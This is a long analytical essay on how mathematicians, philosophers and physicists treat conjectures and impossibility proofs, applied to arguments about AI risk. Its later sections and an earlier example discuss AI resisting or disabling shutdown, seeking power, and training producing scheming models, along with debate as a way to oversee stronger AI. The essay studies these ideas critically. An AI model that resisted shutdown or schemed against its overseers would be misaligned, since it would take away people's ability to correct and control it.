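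The failures are so far out because the largest values of M(n)/√n grow so slowly. On one estimate, they grow roughly in step with a power of log log log n. Going from Mertens's 10,000 cases to 10¹⁶ is a trillion-fold increase, but it raises log log log n only from 0.8 to 1.3, so the computing had barely begun to test the conjecture. (Pólya asked in 1919 whether a similar pattern always holds. It first fails at 906,150,257.) The objection that weak AI systems couldn't have shown dangerous power-seeking, even if strong ones will, has the same form. But number theorists could calculate how little their cases tested, and nobody has done so for AI.

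### Jaffe and Quinn's proposal, and Thurston's reply

Mathematicians disagree about how to present a claim they believe but haven't proved. The question became pressing around 1990, when physicists working on string theory and related subjects were making striking mathematical predictions without proving them. In 1993 Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics*, welcomed the ideas but wanted rules. They called speculative work "theoretical" mathematics and compared proof to experiment in the natural sciences, because both test speculation and often turn up something unexpected.

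Jaffe and Quinn argued that speculation had gone well when everyone recognised it as speculation. André Weil's conjectures of the 1940s guided algebraic geometry for decades, and the main credit went to the people who proved them. Speculation had gone badly when someone presented it as established and took the credit. Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper, which founded modern topology, "claimed too much, proved too little", and the subject took fifteen or twenty years to start developing properly. A brilliant Italian school of geometers collapsed after a generation of loose proofs. Someone who fills the gaps in a famous "theorem" gets little reward, and until the gaps are filled nobody knows which results they can rely on. Jaffe and Quinn therefore proposed that speculative papers should use "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and that mathematicians should reserve a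 large share of the credit for the proof.

One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston, whose geometrization conjecture describes the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces. Thurston replied in 1994 with *On proof and progress in mathematics*, in which he objected to placing all of mathematics on a single scale from speculation to rigour. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote this reply often forget that he was defending his own work. He thought the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that a system which rewards people for theorems neglects much of what achieves this. His evidence was partly personal. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers), and other mathematicians left the field. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into giving others the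 ideas and tools, and the field grew. Grigori Perelman proved the geometrization conjecture in 2002 and 2003.

Thurston was right that a label doesn't measure how useful a piece of work is, but his reply doesn't answer most of the case for labels, because a reader who wants to build on a claim still needs to know whether it has a proof. Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* adds that a style which does harm in mathematics may be suitable in physics. Physicists have experiments to correct them. By that reasoning, labels are most needed in a field with few proofs and few decisive experiments, which describes much of the debate about AI risk.

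### Theorems with a named assumption

Theoretical computer scientists have a way of building on unproved claims without hiding them. They give a hardness assumption a name and an exact wording, then prove theorems that begin "if this hypothesis is true". Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, describe three such hypotheses:

- The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The hypothesis is that no method takes fewer than about n² steps, or more exactly that no exponent below 2 is possible.
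- The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis is the same claim with exponent 3, for finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points.
- The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula with n variables. It holds that nobody can do this in (2 − ε)ⁿ steps for any fixed ε above zero, which would be substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

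Reductions connect many other problems to these three. For example, computer scientists compare folded RNA molecules by finding the sequence of edits with the lowest total weight that turns one tree-shaped structure into another. A method with an exponent below 3 exists for this problem if and only if one exists for shortest paths. Anyone who failed to find such a method for comparing trees therefore knew that success would have required a breakthrough on shortest paths too.

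In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the first two hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. Known reductions turn both problems into computing a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Fast multiplication methods normally compute every entry. The new algorithm adapts one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 by leaving out the operations used only to compute unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other multiplication methods and failed. So the main part of the algorithm had been in print for more than forty years, and leading experts' failed attempts to refute the hypotheses had been weaker evidence than they seemed.

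Because of the reductions, computer scientists could list almost at once what the discovery changed. Tree comparison and many other problems got faster algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had no improvement for problems whose hardness had been derived from SETH. But later that month, an OpenAI model refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. SETH implies that hypothesis, so SETH is false too. Some claims derived from SETH may still be true, but SETH no longer supports them.

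None of this made a conditional theorem false. "If the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" remains correct when the hypothesis is false, and the reduction in its proof can now be used to build a faster algorithm. FOCS, a leading theory conference, had "3SUM Is Really Hard" among its *accepted papers* for 2026. The title no longer looks accurate, but the paper's theorem is a reduction and is still true. Older proofs that shortest paths require n³ operations also remain valid, because they cover only algorithms restricted to certain kinds of step, and the new algorithm uses others.

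### How long-held beliefs fared in 2026

In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) highlights several that settled decades-old questions. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Days later, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the claim that NP-hard problems have no efficient solutions. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the next results, on matrices and Fourier transforms.

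| Belief | True? | What the 2026 results established |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | Yes | A proof |
| VP ≠ VNP | Yes | Two proofs |
| 3SUM has exponent 2 | No | Exponent 1.9992 or lower |
| All-pairs shortest paths has exponent 3 | No | Exponent 2.9995 or lower |
| Multiplying n-digit numbers takes n log n steps | No | n times log n to a power just below 1 |
| A Fourier transform of n numbers takes n log n steps | No | About n × √(log n) steps, and no fewer |
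| Matrix multiplication has exponent 2 | No | Exponent exactly 9/4 |
| Solving formulas with three-term clauses takes exponential time | No | Roughly exp(n/√(log n)) steps |

The kind of evidence behind a belief did not cleanly separate the true beliefs from the false ones. The Riemann hypothesis, which was true, had checked cases, a good heuristic model and many confirmed consequences. The false beliefs rested on nobody having found anything better, but VP ≠ VNP also owed much of its support to failed searches for an efficient method, and it turned out to be true. Expert opinion had a mixed record as well. Aaronson recalls that many colleagues doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, about the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions to certain problems, and OpenAI's model proved it. Others were extremely confident that matrix multiplication had exponent 2. Aaronson showed better judgement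 by saying that he had seen no strong argument on either side.

### False in the letter

A hypothesis that a problem is hard can be false with little effect on people who relied on it in practice. Lowering an exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the number of steps by n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2%. Halving the number of steps requires n to be about 10³⁷⁶, or about 10⁶⁰² for shortest paths. These figures ignore fixed overheads, which are likely to be larger for the new algorithms. The improvement to multiplication is even smaller. Aaronson gives the power of log n as about 0.9999999999999, so for numbers with a trillion digits the saving is less than one part in a trillion.

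A tiny improvement may still be an early sign of a larger one. The October result for the Fourier transform was as slight as the one for multiplication, but seven weeks later OpenAI had replaced log n with roughly its square root. For a million numbers, that would mean about a quarter as many steps if the overheads were equal. The same paper proved that nobody can do better with the usual kind of circuit, so people know where the improvements end in this case, but they don't know for 3SUM.

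In cryptography, the size of a break matters to everyone who uses the system. Suppose an attack halves the 128-bit strength of a digital signature scheme. Forging a signature then takes 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, about 18 billion billion times fewer, and nobody should keep relying on the scheme at that key length. Standards bodies therefore put candidate schemes through years of public review, since an attack found before deployment puts no user at risk.

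People can also misjudge the practical effect of a conjecture that turns out to be true. In November a start-up used Claude to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which rules out one type of quantum speed-up on yes-or-no questions about random data. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos announced that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson answered that hardly anyone had expected that type of speed-up, and that the proof doesn't affect the ones people do expect, such as quantum factoring. Domingos partly withdrew the remark. He had relied on a bad bridging premise, that ruling out this type of speed-up would rule out the others. The argument that the halting problem makes AI safety research useless has a similar flaw.

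### No base rate

The year's dramatic cases are the ones that made news, so they don't show that experts' conjectures are usually wrong or that AI can prove nearly anything. Speaking of an earlier batch of results, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, as thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

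*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%, in its October release. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of those and special cases for another 27%. Of the 372 results, 78 (21%) were counterexamples, but the share of all conjectures that are false may be different, because the problems a model can solve aren't a random sample and a counterexample may be easier to find than a proof. Suppose for simplicity that each problem was a conjecture and that the counterexamples were the only refutations. Then the share of the 4,000 that are false could be anywhere from 2%, if all the unsolved conjectures are true, to 93%, if they are all false.

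### When machine proof is cheap

Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the release used about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. Writing "one could probably show" used to save a busy expert weeks of work on a proof. At that price, anyone can now give the claim to a machine if it is exact and fairly routine.

Failing to find a proof is also informative if the claim was supposed to be easy to prove. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a lemma has a proof, and a machine would find 90% of such proofs if they exist. If the machine finds nothing, the probability that a proof exists falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.30), or about 19%. If the problem is so hard that the machine would find only 9% of existing proofs, the same failure lowers the probability only from 70% to about 68%. An author who calls a claim probably provable usually means that it should be easy to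 prove, so it is fair to ask whether they have tried.

It is often harder to tell whether the machine proved what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code, and an error in any definition could change what the conjecture means.

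The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it before anyone had a proof. Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded the statement to suit the proof, as *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the 17 million lines of code prove exactly that statement, and that several proof checkers accepted the proof. Using several checkers is a sensible precaution, since flaws came to light in Lean's own checker during the summer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes these flaws and new checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability.

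A correct proof doesn't necessarily give people the understanding that Thurston cared about. Cornelißen observes that nobody had yet understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when the community certified it. The Unique Games proof has also been hard to understand. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. After studying it for a few weeks with other experts, she gave a three-hour public lecture on the new construction, but the lecture didn't reach the last main part of the argument. Jaffe and Quinn feared that speculation would leave other people to supply the proofs. Here, people have been left to explain a proof that a machine produced.

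Conferences have begun to reward explanation directly. STOC is a leading theory conference, and its *Explaining the New Policies* for the 2027 meeting states that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI but must disclose it, put their names to the work and make the work public. Each may submit at most five papers. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a human author to give a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that shows their own grasp of the ideas, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800, but STOC's public list shows 1,665 despite the limit on papers per author. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports a similar proposal for hiring, under which departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July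 2026 onwards and test more carefully how well the candidate understands them.

### Habits that need an exact statement

Many of these practices require a claim with exact wording. A conditional theorem needs a hypothesis that could clearly turn out to be false, and a proof checker needs a formula. A single counterexample refuted Pólya's pattern because everyone agreed on what would count as one. Nobody can refute "advanced AI will tend to seek power" that way until someone defines "tend" and "power".

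Stating a claim formally is therefore part of testing it. When Turner and colleagues defined their terms, the strongest version of the claim about power turned out to be false, and weaker versions could be proved. But a formal version can differ from the original claim, as in the Ingenia theorem, which treated "human behaviour" as any distribution of data. Buzzard's question about whether the code states the intended theorem matters more here, because number theorists had agreed on what Riemann's function was long before anyone wrote it in Lean, while AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how to define "harm", "aligned" or "human-like". A machine could therefore prove a theorem about any of these terms without settling the original dispute.

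Pólya's method does not require an exact statement of the conjecture. A vague conjecture can still imply a prediction definite enough to be false, such as that a certain kind of model will disable its off switch in a certain test more often than a weaker model does. Checking the prediction can change how likely the conjecture is to be true, provided that its supporters agree beforehand that it implies the prediction.

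An author can write "I expect" instead of "it follows", and a reader can ask for the reasoning, however loosely a claim is worded. Minsky and Papert labeled their guess about layered networks an "intuitive judgment", but many readers still confused it with the theorems in the same book. People who repeat a claim therefore have to repeat its label too.

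## How philosophers and physicists treat possibility and impossibility claims

A mathematician can show that something is possible by constructing an example. Philosophers often argue about things that nobody can construct, so they rely on imagination instead. In one well-known argument, philosophers start from the claim that people can conceive of a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no conscious experience. They infer that zombies are possible, and then that consciousness must be something more than the physical facts. Many critics dispute the first inference, from what people can conceive to what could exist.

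### Logical, physical and practical possibility

Suppose someone wants to send a probe to Proxima Centauri, a star about 4.2 light years away. A journey of one year by clocks on Earth is logically possible, because the description contains no contradiction, but it is physically impossible, because the probe would have to travel at more than four times the speed of light. A journey of 50 years breaks no law of physics, but it isn't practically possible, because nobody today can build a probe that travels at 8% of the speed of light. A journey of 75,000 years is practically possible, because the Voyager 1 probe, launched in 1977, is already moving fast enough, though in another direction.

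Philosophers also discuss metaphysical possibility, which covers ways the world could have been if the laws of nature had been different. David Chalmers, who defends the zombie argument, describes a metaphysically possible world as one that God could have created. He thinks conceivability can be a guide to this kind of possibility, but finds it very implausible that conceivability establishes physical possibility. So imagining the one-year journey, however vividly, gives no reason to think a probe could make it.

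### When conceiving is evidence

Whatever is actual is possible, so people can learn about many possibilities by observing the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* contrasts this with knowledge of what could have been the case but isn't, which is harder to explain. Stephen Yablo proposed in 1993 that people are justified in judging something possible if they can imagine a world that they take to make it true.

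Imagining that a claim is true requires more than understanding it. Anyone can understand the statement that Goldbach's conjecture is false, and can picture mathematicians announcing a counterexample. But those mathematicians could be wrong, so the picture contains only evidence that the conjecture is false. To imagine the conjecture being false, one would have to imagine a particular even number greater than 2 and see that no two primes add up to it.

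Chalmers calls a statement negatively conceivable if nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone, and positively conceivable if someone can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. Goldbach's conjecture and its negation are both negatively conceivable at present, yet one of them is impossible, because a false mathematical statement couldn't have been true. Chalmers therefore also distinguishes statements that seem conceivable at first from those that are ideally conceivable, meaning that they would remain conceivable under any better reasoning.

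The remaining distinction deals with discoveries about the world. It seems conceivable that water is not H₂O, but if water is H₂O, then arguably nothing else could be water. Chalmers answers that people who conceive of this have a real possibility in mind, a world where the clear liquid in rivers and lakes is some other substance, but they wrongly describe that liquid as water. With this qualification, Chalmers defends the view that whatever is ideally and positively conceivable is possible.

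Even if the view is right, it is hard to use, because nobody can be sure that further reasoning won't expose a contradiction. In practice, people can only judge what seems conceivable after some thought. *Conceivability as an Inductive Guide to Possibility* treats these judgments as ordinary evidence, to be weighed by their track record. Things that seem conceivable seldom turn out to be incoherent, and those that do are mainly complicated stories. We can therefore be confident that there could be an apple in a basket, but less confident that an elaborate scenario with many interacting parts is possible.

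### Van Inwagen's scepticism

According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), Peter van Inwagen accepts that people know that many things close to everyday life and science are possible, but denies that they can know, or even reasonably believe, that remote things such as disembodied souls are possible. He compares judging what is possible to judging distances by eye, which works well across a field but led people to badly wrong beliefs about the distances of the Sun and stars.

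Van Inwagen argues, for example, that people who think they have imagined transparent iron are fooling themselves. They can picture a clear block and call it iron, but the picture leaves out what would make the block iron and what would let light through it. By Yablo's standard, they would need to imagine a world in enough detail to make it true that some iron there is transparent, and they can't.

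*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that van Inwagen's argument would also undermine everyday claims. People who say that the furniture in a room could have been arranged differently don't describe the alternative down to its atoms either. In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri raise two problems for Yablo's account, which van Inwagen assumes. If there are other ways to learn what is possible, failing Yablo's test doesn't show that someone lacks knowledge. People know that they could rearrange the furniture because they have moved similar furniture before. This reply defends everyday claims, but it gives much less support to claims about transparent iron or disembodied souls, which have no such precedents. Van Inwagen's caution about remote cases therefore seems reasonable even if his argument for it is flawed.

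### Failures of imagination

People also make the opposite inference, from being unable to imagine something to its being impossible. In his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, Daniel Dennett called this Philosophers' Syndrome, mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. Many people can't imagine how events in silicon chips could amount to conscious experience. Dennett pointed out that it is just as hard to imagine how events in brain cells could do so, yet nobody concludes that people aren't conscious. Substituting brain cells for chips in this way shows that the difficulty of imagining a conscious machine is poor evidence that one is impossible, though it leaves open whether one is possible.

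Failing to imagine something is better evidence that it is impossible if one has searched thoroughly. Someone who can't think of a way to place three pawns on a two-by-two board so that no two touch, even at a corner, can check all four arrangements and be certain that there isn't one. For most disputed questions nobody has a list of the options, so failing to find one that works may only mean that people have overlooked it.

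### How-possibly explanations

The remedy for a failure of imagination is to show how the thing could happen. The philosopher of history William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), described a baseball game on the radio. The announcer said that a ball was going to hit high up on the fence, then said that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't see how. The fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field.

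Many philosophers at the time held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and earlier circumstances, so that one could have predicted it. Nobody could have predicted the catch from the presence of a ladder, and the story leaves out why the fielder made the effort. Dray argued that the explanation is still complete because it answers the listeners' question. An explanation of how something was possible only has to remove the reason for thinking it couldn't happen. It doesn't have to show that the event had to happen, as an explanation of why it happened would.

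Dray found the same pattern in historical writing. The king's council decided to dissolve the Short Parliament of 1640 even though the Earl of Strafford, an influential adviser to Charles I, opposed doing so. One historian explained that Strafford had arrived late at the meeting. This explains how the council could make the decision despite his influence, but not why the other members wanted it.

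Dray thought that such explanations identify a necessary condition of the event. Reiner later pointed out that this is too strong, since the fielder might have reached the ball in some other way. The ladder was a necessary part of one set of conditions that was sufficient for the catch. *How to Explain How-Possibly* adds that showing that something is possible is different from explaining how it is possible. Listeners who trusted the announcer's report already knew that the catch was possible, but they still couldn't imagine how the fielder had done it.

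In Dray's cases the event is known to have happened. Later philosophers applied the idea to scientific models of processes that may never have occurred. In *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, Grüne-Yanoff discusses Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling scattered two kinds of token over a checkerboard. A token moves to a vacant square if more than half of its neighbours are of the other kind. A token with eight neighbours therefore stays where it is even if four of them are of the other kind, yet after enough moves the two kinds occupy separate areas of the board.

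Schelling's model gave people a reason to doubt the common belief that segregation requires racist preferences, because on his board a mere wish not to be in the minority was enough to produce it. He did not claim that the board represented any real city or that people move house by this rule. A policymaker who had assumed that reducing prejudice would end segregation can learn something useful from the model, but it provides no evidence about how much of the segregation in Chicago, say, is due to racism.

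Grüne-Yanoff's second example concerns a hypothesis that the evidence seemed to exclude. George Ainslie held that people value a reward in inverse proportion to how long they must wait for it. This suggests that people should be very impulsive, but most addicts eventually overcome their addiction. Ainslie's model adds that people treat today's choice as a sign of what they will choose later, so giving in once makes all the later rewards of self-control look less likely. With this addition, the hypothesis fits the evidence. Ainslie accepted that controlled experiments couldn't examine self-prediction, so the model shows only that the hypothesis could be true.

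The value of a how-possibly explanation depends on how confident people were that the event was impossible. Suppose someone is 80% sure that an event can't happen, and would give it a 30% chance if it could. Their overall probability is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. An explanation that convinces them that the event is possible raises this to 30%. For someone who was only 5% sure that the event was impossible, the same explanation raises the probability from 28.5% to 30%. In both cases the 30% has to come from other evidence, and further explanations of how the event could happen won't raise it unless they also show that the event is likely.

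### Von Neumann's proof

Physicists have sometimes taken a proof of impossibility to show more than it did. Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance, so that the probabilities only reflect our ignorance. In a 1932 book on the foundations of quantum mechanics, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that nobody could add such variables to the theory. For that to be possible, he wrote, "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false".

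Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out the four assumptions of the proof. Two of them link each physical quantity to a mathematical object called an operator, in a way that preserves sums and other functions. Another is that every quantity has an average value over a large group of systems, however one measures it. The last is that averages add, so that for any quantities R and S and any numbers a and b,

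Exp(aR + bS) = a Exp(R) + b Exp(S),

where Exp is the average. Von Neumann applied this rule even to quantities that nobody can measure together.

Electron spin illustrates the proof. In suitable units, measuring the spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let X and Z be the spins along two directions at right angles, and D the spin along the direction halfway between them. The operators of quantum mechanics satisfy X + Z = √2 × D. Suppose that hidden variables fix all three results, and consider a group of electrons with the same hidden variables. Every electron in the group gives the same results x, z and d, so these are also the averages, and the rule requires x + z = √2 × d. But x + z can only be 2, 0 or −2, while √2 × d is about 1.41 or −1.41, so no such group can exist.

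Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and mathematician, found the gap in 1935. The rule holds for the groups of particles that quantum mechanics describes, but nothing shows that it must hold for smaller groups picked out by hidden variables. Suppose every electron in a large group has d = +1. Quantum mechanics then predicts averages of about 0.71 for X and for Z. The group would have these averages if about 71% of the electrons had x = z = +1 and the rest were split equally between x = +1, z = −1 and x = −1, z = +1. The two averages add up to 1.41, as the theory requires, although no single electron obeys the rule. Hermann concluded that "the proof runs in a circle", because assuming the rule for the smaller groups already assumes that no hidden feature distinguishes them.

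Few physicists noticed Hermann's objection. John Bell published the same objection in 1966 without knowing of hers. He called von Neumann's assumption a peculiar property of quantum states and saw no reason to require it of hidden states.

A counterexample had existed for much of this time. Louis de Broglie had presented a theory in 1927 in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. David Bohm rediscovered and completed it in 1952. If the particles' starting positions have the right statistical distribution, the theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. An electron's result in a spin measurement depends on its starting position and on how the experimenter has set up the apparatus, so the electron need not carry values of X, Z and D that add up. Bell later praised de Broglie as an inspiration to those who suspect that impossibility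 proofs prove only a lack of imagination. (Bell's own impossibility proofs have lasted rather better.)

### What von Neumann claimed

Some philosophers think this story is unfair to von Neumann. Dieks (2018) argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded every kind of hidden variable. On this reading, he showed that any theory with hidden variables must depart from the structure of quantum mechanics, in which operators represent physical quantities. Bohm's theory does depart from it. Dieks and Jeffrey Bub also read the rule about averages as defining the sum of two quantities that nobody can measure together, so on their view it can't be a false assumption.

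Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines such sums, by adding the operators. Given that definition, the rule about averages is a substantive claim, and it can fail for the smaller groups even if quantum mechanics is correct. They seem to be right about the logic, but what von Neumann meant is harder to settle. The phrase "objectively false" suggests a sweeping claim, but he might have meant the theory's mathematical structure rather than its predictions. On either reading, the theorem does not rule out a theory like Bohm's, although many physicists had thought it did.

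Bell also proved a better theorem. He required averages to add only for quantities that can be measured together, and still excluded hidden variables for all but the simplest quantum systems. He then questioned an assumption of his own proof, that the result of measuring one quantity doesn't depend on which others are measured with it. Bohm's theory violates that assumption, so Bell's theorem doesn't exclude it, but the theorem does show that any hidden-variable theory for those systems must give up the assumption.

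### What no-go theorems are for

Physicists call results of this kind no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines one as an argument that a set of physically motivated assumptions is incompatible with certain predictions of a theory, so at least one assumption must be given up. The most famous is Bell's theorem of 1964, about measurements on widely separated particles. It shows that if experimenters can choose their measurement settings freely, no theory in which each result depends only on local causes can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Bohm's theory matches them by allowing distant particles to influence one another instantly.

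Dardashti (2021) notes in *No-Go Theorems* that no-go theorems have stopped whole research programmes, but concludes that physicists have often drawn the wrong lesson from them. On this account, the theorems are mainly useful for directing attention to what has to be given up, which might be the goal itself, a physical assumption, the wider theoretical framework or the mathematics used to express the assumptions.

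Dardashti illustrates this with attempts to combine the symmetries of space and time with internal symmetries, which relate different kinds of particle. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the two could be combined only in a trivial way. Their proof assumed that symmetries have the structure of a Lie algebra. This was the standard mathematical description at the time, and hardly anyone had regarded its use as an assumption about nature. In the 1970s physicists used a more general structure and found a combination that the theorem didn't cover, now called supersymmetry.

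A no-go theorem can also stop being a constraint when the purpose changes. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, points out that some striking results in debates about the nature of reality do not limit engineers who want to reproduce quantum statistics with ordinary machines. For example, Bell's theorem assumes that the two sides of an experiment can't influence each other, but an engineer can run a wire between the two halves of a machine.

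No-go theorems are still useful. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, writes that physicists have a "love-hate relationship" with them, because they reduce the number of theories worth considering. A physicist who wants to avoid a theorem's conclusion at least knows that one of its assumptions has to fail, and can ask what would be lost by abandoning each.

Mathematicians label unproven claims as conjectures and accept a theorem permanently once it has a correct proof, because they are free to choose its assumptions. Physicists accept the same proof but treat its assumptions as claims about nature, any of which might be false. Philosophers often have neither a proof nor an experiment, so they argue about how far to trust imagination. Their possibility claims deserve less confidence the further those claims go beyond what people have observed.

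## What the cases share and how to judge such arguments

The seven cases from the AI debate have the same parts: a result, a bridging premise, and a conclusion that someone wants to draw.

| Case | What people used it to argue | Result | Bridging premise | Strongest reply | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | Nobody can make a superintelligence safe | Proved: no program can judge without error whether every program is harmful | A useful superintelligence must be able to run any program | Engineers can choose a system that they are able to check | Sound theorem, but it doesn't rule out safe systems |
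| Complexity proofs | AI can't match people or do complex tasks | Proved under a hardness assumption: no efficient learner succeeds on all data. Each token also gets limited computation | Human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst data, and extra tokens don't help | The first argument would also rule out image recognition, and models can write more tokens | Neither result sets a limit on what AI systems can do |
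| Possible goals | A superintelligence will probably have bad goals | Argued, not proved: almost any goal can go with high intelligence | Training picks goals roughly in proportion to their number | The same counting predicts that networks never generalise | Secure as a claim about possibility, with no agreed probability |
| Coherence | Capable AI will maximise expected utility | Proved: preferences that meet four axioms fit a utility function | Capable agents will meet the axioms and care about outcomes | Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function | Sound theorem, which supports at most a pressure towards coherence |
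| Power-seeking | AI will resist shutdown and seek power | Proved: in some environments, most rearrangements of a reward function favour keeping options open | The goals that training produces resemble random rearrangements | An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged ones | Sound theorems of disputed relevance |
| Debate | People can supervise AI more capable than themselves | Proved: honest debaters can win under stated conditions | Real arguments, judges and trained debaters meet those conditions | Flaws can be too costly to find, and judges make mistakes | Improving theorems and mixed experiments |
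| No-coincidence conjecture | Researchers can explain what networks do | Conjectured, with exact wording | Explanations exist for trained networks and people can find them | An explanation might exist that nobody could find | Open |

### Where the errors were

In most of these cases the mathematics is right, but the bridging premise is false or has little support. Often the problem is that a word means one thing in the proof and another in the conclusion. In the Ingenia theorem, "human behaviour" means any distribution of data, and in the theorems about power, "most goals" means most rearrangements of a reward function. A reader who checks only the proof won't notice the change in meaning, because the proof uses its own definition consistently.

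Mistakes in the mathematics were less common and easier to deal with. Yao's proof that safe networks have measure zero contradicts its own first step. Turner's first result on power was partly circular, and the first preprint on prover-estimator debate defined stability wrongly. Other researchers found the last two mistakes, and better theorems followed. Disputes about bridging premises last longer because nobody can settle them by finding a faulty line in a proof. The coherence case differed from both, because writers cited a theorem that nobody had proved.

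The useful results came from people who claimed little more than they had shown. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence to guarantee good aims, and it doesn't depend on a probability estimate. Irving and colleagues called their first theorem about debate an analogy, which gave them a reason to look for its weak points. Later proofs gave experimenters something definite to measure.

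### Whether both sides meet the same standard

Some arguments for risk have nearly the same form as arguments against it. Sceptics have used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that machines can't learn much, and pessimists have used the strict counting argument to conclude that training will produce schemers. Both groups reason as if the outcome were picked at random from a list of possibilities. The reply to both is that neither data nor training is random in that way. Anyone who accepts this reply to one argument needs a reason to reject it as a reply to the other.

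People used the halting argument to say that AI can't be safe and the Ingenia theorem to say that it can't be capable. In both cases, they reasoned that because no method works for every problem, none works for the particular problem in question.

People haven't judged these arguments by a consistent standard. Writers worried about AI cited the missing coherence theorems for about fifteen years, whereas the Ingenia theorem met a detailed rebuttal in the year it appeared. On the other side, Belrose and Pope refuted a counting argument and then confidently estimated that scheming is very unlikely, which the refutation didn't support. A handful of prominent cases can't show which side is worse. Ord and colleagues expect the problem on both sides, because people who build models tend to reach the answer they want, which is safety for a project's advocates and danger for its opponents.

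### Should untested theory count?

Some critics think the arguments for catastrophe fail whatever their steps, because no observation could count against them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three critics founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in whether the arguments succeed. They more or less admit this at the start, where they remark that their own critics expect their work to destroy the world.

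Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences alien to ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues object that the chapter defending this contains a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real models. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it without waiting for a hostile superintelligence.

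In the discussion of the essay, one reader replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so the theory predicts its absence now. The same reader complained that critics dismiss experiments that do produce such behaviour as artificial, even when the experimenters meant only to show that it was possible. Yudkowsky had already answered this type of charge in a 2024 dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a fraudster called Bernie Bankman repays his first investors, and someone infers that he is honest. The investors have observed only the repayments. Inferring honesty from them requires a theory about why people repay money, so the optimist relies on theory as well.

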